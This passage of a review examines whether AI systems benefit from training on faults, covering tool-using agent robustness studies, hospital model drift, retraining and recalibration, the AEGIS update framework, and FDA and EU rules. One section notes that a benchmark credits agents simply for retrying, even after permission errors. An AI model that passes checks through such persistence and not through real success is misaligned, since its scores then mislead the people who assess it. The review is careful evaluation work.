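Too much noise during training can lower an agent's performance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers trained a small agent with tools that failed at random, then tested it with tools that always worked. Low failure rates did little harm, but a 10% failure rate clearly lowered the agent's performance. Chen and colleagues' gradual approach and use of undisturbed practice attempts may have helped them avoid this.

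### The closest to a fair experiment

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a two-copy comparison. Their control was a public agent with 3 billion parameters, trained to use tools on 4,000 ordinary examples. They trained another agent from the same starting model, with the same code and settings, but on disturbed examples instead of ordinary ones. The disturbances included typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions.

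They deliberately left out faults that occur while a tool is running, such as timeouts and server errors. The training still helped with these faults, contrary to their prediction. The new agent closed about 27% of the gap between the control's accuracy in normal conditions and under such faults. On 199 tasks without disturbances, the two agents were about equally accurate, at 64.3% and 63.8%.

For instance, if faults cut the control's accuracy from 64% to 45%, closing 27% of the gap would give the new agent an accuracy of about 50%. It would still do worse with faults than without them, but it would have gained from exposure to disturbances, because it did better than the control on a kind of disturbance that neither had been trained on.

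Zhou and colleagues trained only one agent on fully disturbed examples and compared it with a single control, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gain. The greater variety of the disturbed examples could also explain some of it.

The test may also reward agents simply for retrying. It returns an error the first time the agent calls a tool, then gives full credit if the agent's next call is correct. An agent that has learned to keep trying will do well, even when the error means that it lacks permission and a real tool would return the same error again. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the agent more persistent.

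A broader test would include faults that retrying can't fix. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes suitable training examples. In some, a tool returns something unexpected and the agent has to correct its next step. Others have no solution, so the agent has to recognise this and stop.

In all these agent experiments, developers chose the disturbances and applied them during training. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a way to test whether an agent can also gain from faults it meets in use. Researchers inject a fault into a computer cluster, record what the agent does and whether it works, and let the agent look up that record during the next incident. The paper's subtitle describes its case study as a "falsification" of compounding gains from this kind of memory, so recording past faults does not guarantee steady improvement.

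The table compares the main claims with the requirements of a fair experiment.

| Claim | What improved | Control without the disturbance | Unseen disturbances | Normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | Nothing, as quality fell by about a third | No | No | Tested, but the systems did not learn |
| Parameter removal | Accuracy on attacked images | Neither network trained on attacks | No | Unclear |
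| Traffic control | Travel time compared with another learning system | No | Larger disruptions of the same kind | Not retested after disruption |
| Drone navigation | Rewards compared with other methods | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Industrial testbed | Deviation during later attacks | No | Attack types unknown | No test of adaptation |
| Adversarial training for place recognition | Accuracy on attacked images | Only the original model | Not shown | Accuracy fell |
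| Agents trained with noisy users and tools | Success under noise | Yes | Not shown separately | Slightly better |
| Agents trained on disturbed examples | Accuracy when tools fail | Yes, but only one | Yes | About the same |

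## Can a hospital system safely learn from the changes it meets?

A hospital system can learn from change fairly safely if someone finds the cause of the change before updating the model, and if each new version has to pass a test before it reaches patients. Models updated every few weeks or months outperform models left unchanged in most studies that compare the two. But an update can do harm, especially if the new version learns from faulty data or too few patients.

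### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose a hospital introduces a new charting form on a Tuesday. Until then, about 20% of ward patients had no recorded respiratory rate when the deterioration model ran. On Wednesday the figure is 60%.

A simple alarm would catch this. With 200 patients a day and a normal rate of 20%, chance alone moves the daily figure by about 2.8 percentage points (one standard error), so an alarm set at three standard errors would sound at 28.5%. The hospital would need an alarm for every input, though, and with 97 inputs that varied independently, it would get about one false alarm a week. Requiring two days in a row above the threshold would remove nearly all of these but delay real alarms by a day.

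Davis and colleagues warn that a statistically significant change may make no difference to patients. When a model's inputs change, they would update it only if its accuracy has suffered in a way that matters clinically. An alarm about changed inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, which can begin long before anyone knows the outcomes.

An analyst might open the records of ten patients whose respiratory rate is missing. If the records contain the nurses' counts, the feed has lost them. If not, the nurses have stopped entering them, and someone has to ask the ward why, because the right response depends on the reason.

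| What the analyst finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Nurses enter the rate, but the model doesn't receive it | Repair the feed |
| Deterioration has become more common, but the model still ranks patients well | Recalibrate |
| Nurses now count breaths only for patients who worry them, and will continue to | Retrain on records from the new routine, or drop the input |
| The cause is unknown, or the repair will take days | Use a fallback, such as a paper early-warning score |
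| Nothing restores acceptable performance | Shut the model down |

Davis and colleagues point out that licences for commercial models can forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining them locally, and that hospitals have had to switch off some commercial tools after finding drift. Staff also need to know when a model has been updated or switched back on. A surgical risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons displays a banner after each update, but staff probably need more explanation when a model returns after a long pause.

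### Why retraining on a broken feed makes matters worse

In this case, the new form saves the respiratory rate in a field that the model doesn't read. For simplicity, suppose the model's estimate depends only on whether a rate is present. Of 1,000 patients, 800 normally have a recorded rate, and 6% of them deteriorate. The other 200 mostly look well, and 1% of them deteriorate. The fault hides the rate from the model for half of the 800.

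| | Patients without a rate | Deteriorations among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| During the fault | 600 | 26 | 4.3% |
| After the repair | 200 | 2 | 1% |

During the fault, the frozen model gives 400 patients a risk of 1% when their true risk is 6%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will assign a risk of 4.3% when the rate is missing. The predicted total will then be correct again, so anyone checking only the total would think the problem was over. But the model still can't distinguish the 400 patients from the 200 who look well. Once an engineer repairs the feed, the retrained model will predict about nine deteriorations among those 200 patients instead of two.

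A unit error can do more damage. If lactate arrives in the wrong unit, so that a normal 2 reads as 18, a model retrained on these readings will learn that 18 is normal. Once the unit is corrected, a dangerously high result of 10 will look lower than normal to the model.

It is safer to repair the feed first. The nurses' counts still exist in the record, so the team can restore them to the affected patients' data. If the true values are lost, the team can leave that period out of later training.

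Models that learn continually also face this problem. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) presents a continual learner for clinical data that assumes the input fields stay the same over time. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold when coding standards, instruments or data capture methods change substantially.

A written procedure can also call for retraining before anyone has checked the instrument. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a laboratory tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Its developers plan to retrain it every six months, and immediately whenever its accuracy falls below any of four targets. They release a new version only if its AUROC at least matches the current version's on recent data kept out of training. This is a sensible safeguard, but if a faulty instrument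 caused the drop in accuracy, the training and test data could both contain the fault, and the new version might pass because it had learned the fault. Checking the instrument before retraining would avoid this, as would a second test on older samples known to be sound.

### Recalibrate or retrain?

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking and corrects its risks. If deterioration rises from 4% to 6% in a bad influenza season, and the patients who deteriorate look the same as before, the hospital only has to add one constant to every logit:

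ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) = 0.43

A prediction of 10% then becomes about 15%. Recalibration can't restore information that the model no longer receives, so it would not have solved the problem with the charting form.

Retraining re-estimates the whole relationship between inputs and outcome, which takes far more data. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting the score on only 250 newly labelled people lowered its median AUROC by about 0.04 in each of four surveys, compared with leaving it alone. A typical sample of that size contained just 19 to 27 suicide attempts. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, collecting 25 events would take about 500 patients, so a small hospital that retrains every month could easily make its model worse.

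Simple corrections often do well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports on a model for patients in hospital with COVID-19. After every 500 new patients, the system checked the model on the latest 2,000 and updated it if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. Every method of updating reduced that gap by about ten percentage points compared with the original model, and all ranked patients about equally well. Adjusting only the intercept worked almost as well as adjusting both the intercept and the slope.

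Updating does not always fix calibration. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, heart disease models trained on newer records kept their AUROC within 2%, but their calibration barely improved when the outcome's frequency had shifted a lot. One likely reason is that even the newer training records came from years when the outcome had a different frequency. The COVID-19 system, by contrast, corrected itself using data from its most recent patients.

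### Frozen and updated models compared

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* provides the clearest comparison of retraining schedules. It simulated several on real records, using a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed.

| | AUROC, 2019 | AUROC, 2024 | Daily error in beds, 2019 | Daily error in beds, 2024 |
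|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The frozen model increasingly underestimated the number of admissions among high-risk children after 2022. Weekly retraining prevented this, and so did slower schedules. Over the whole period, the average error was 2.57 beds with weekly retraining, 2.61 with fortnightly and 2.73 with monthly, and the differences were not statistically significant. A hospital that retrained monthly would have had about four weeks to review each version, with almost no loss of accuracy.

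For the Western Australian bed forecast, Williams and colleagues also tested regular retraining. The average AUROC was 0.875 for the frozen model and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months again brought no further benefit, with an average of 0.892.

Both models are easy cases for retraining. A hospital knows within a day or so whether it admitted a patient, and a bed forecast influences admissions less than a deterioration alert influences treatment. The results may not carry over to a sepsis model, because its outcomes take longer to confirm and depend partly on the model's alerts.

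A hospital can also wait to update a model until monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, a monitoring system triggered one retraining and two recalibrations. This gave better calibration in a comparison that included the original model, which overestimated risk, and a version retrained every year.

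*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* likewise found that updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. It reports that the triggered updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. That gain would take a model from chance (0.5) to 0.94, so the number may be a misprint, and it is easier to believe that the updates helped than that they helped this much.

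### What can go wrong when a model learns in use

When labels arrive late, a model can be retrained on records that wrongly list sick patients as healthy. Suppose a hospital retrains a sepsis model on the past 30 days of records, and it can take 14 days to confirm a case. Almost half of the records are then too recent to be complete. If the software counts every unconfirmed case as "no sepsis", the new model will underestimate the risk. The team has to wait until the labels are complete, so the model always learns about a change some time after it happened.

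The model's own alerts can also distort the data used to update it. For example, a group of patients might have a 30% risk of deterioration on a ward where the alert threshold is 20%. The alerts lead to treatment that halves the risk, so the next version of the model learns a risk of 15% and stops raising alerts for these patients. Without treatment, their rate of deterioration returns to 30%, and the version after that brings the alerts back. Davis and colleagues describe the first half of this cycle as "updating away useful signals". They say current updating methods can't reliably distinguish a real shift from the effect of a successful alert.

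Another risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability while learning a new one. For example, a model retrained each month on recent patients could forget influenza over the summer. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports forgetting when a model was trained for longer periods on new data. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on intensive-care records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than repeated updates with recent data only. The repeated updates could also produce more false positives while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history suits changes that come and go. But that history includes years when a test or a field meant something else, so recent data are more suitable when a change is permanent.

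A better average can also hide harm to a smaller group. In the invented figures below, a new version catches more deteriorations overall but many fewer among patients on dialysis.

| | Deteriorations | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on dialysis | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 70% | 75% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 70% | 72.5% |

A hospital that approved any version with a higher average would release this one. If it checked the groups separately, it would see the problem here, but with only ten deteriorations among dialysis patients it could easily miss it. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data for monitoring. They also say it is an open question when a hospital should pause a model because it has become less fair.

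### AEGIS

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have developed AEGIS, a framework that applies preset rules to each update of a medical AI system. They published it in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October 2026. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026), it combines procedures for adding new data and retraining, for monitoring performance, and for deciding what to do with the result.

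AEGIS sorts each new version into one of four categories: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review, or rejection. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use may need checking. Separating the two makes sense because installing a bad new version is a different danger from continuing to use an old one that has become unreliable.

If an update to the ward model were rejected and there was no alarm, the hospital would keep the current version. If there was an alarm, the hospital would have no version it could trust and would need its fallback. If an update were approved and there was an alarm, the hospital would have reason to install the new version soon. A system that only approved or rejected updates could not distinguish the two kinds of rejection or indicate that an approved update was urgent.

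The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis, using past data from intensive-care patients, and on one that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. Newsbeast reports that the tests covered all the decision categories. This shows that the rules can work with very different kinds of data, but showing that AEGIS makes patients safer would require comparing hospitals with and without it in live use. The framework only supports decisions. Manufacturers remain responsible for them, and regulators' procedures still apply.

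### What regulators allow

In the United States, a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one.

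A plan for the ward model might allow a new intercept every three months if the hospital has recorded at least 200 confirmed deteriorations and the new version misses no more cases than the current one in any major patient group. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

These plans apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version no longer discusses how urgent the decision is or how far the software automates it, and that more software could therefore fall outside the device rules. A hospital using software outside those rules would have to set its own limits on updates.

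The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no policy but raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

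The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Article 43 requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 72 also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use. These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2028, but the EU's existing device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

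The United States and Europe both let a manufacturer agree on the limits of a planned update beforehand. On such updates, they are closer than suggested by *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts American agility with European accountability. Other countries may follow, because an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance on plans for software updates of this kind, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

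### Controlled stress or locked models?

Some researchers want systems to improve through controlled exposure to disturbances. Jin and Lee support this approach for AI safety in general, arguing that new threats keep accumulating. The hospital bed forecasts support part of the argument, because the frozen model for children's admissions was off by four times as many beds in 2024 as in 2019. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes a moderate version, in which hospitals repeatedly validate a device on local data and fine-tune it throughout its life. The paper acknowledges that this could take more resources than a single validation before release.

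The case for locked models is that a trial or a regulator's review provides evidence about one version, and each update makes that evidence less applicable to the model in use. Staff can also learn how a model behaves if it stays the same. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers behind AEGIS, told Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are locked after approval, and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. Davis, Embí and Matheny see a place for continuous learning, but they warn that hospitals must monitor such models closely in case their performance gets worse.

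The case for locking a model and the case for letting it learn are partly compatible. A locked model still needs monitoring and repairs to its data feeds, and few people who want systems to learn would use an untested version on a ward. Both sides can accept an arrangement in which a copy of the system trains on replayed faults, while patients get a locked version that changes only after review.

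There is still disagreement about how quickly a reviewed change should reach patients, and whether a live system should ever change without a person's approval. For gradual change, the evidence favours less frequent updates, since monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, and six-monthly about as well as quarterly. Sudden change is harder to handle, because a month is a long time to wait when alerts are failing. But the fastest safe response is usually a repair or a fallback, and neither requires the model to learn.

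<!-- Editor's note: AEGIS is described from the news report only. The journal page was refused as "not to be used", and S2 is a preprint of the same paper, so S2 was left out. Its detailed results can be added if the bar does not cover the preprint. -->
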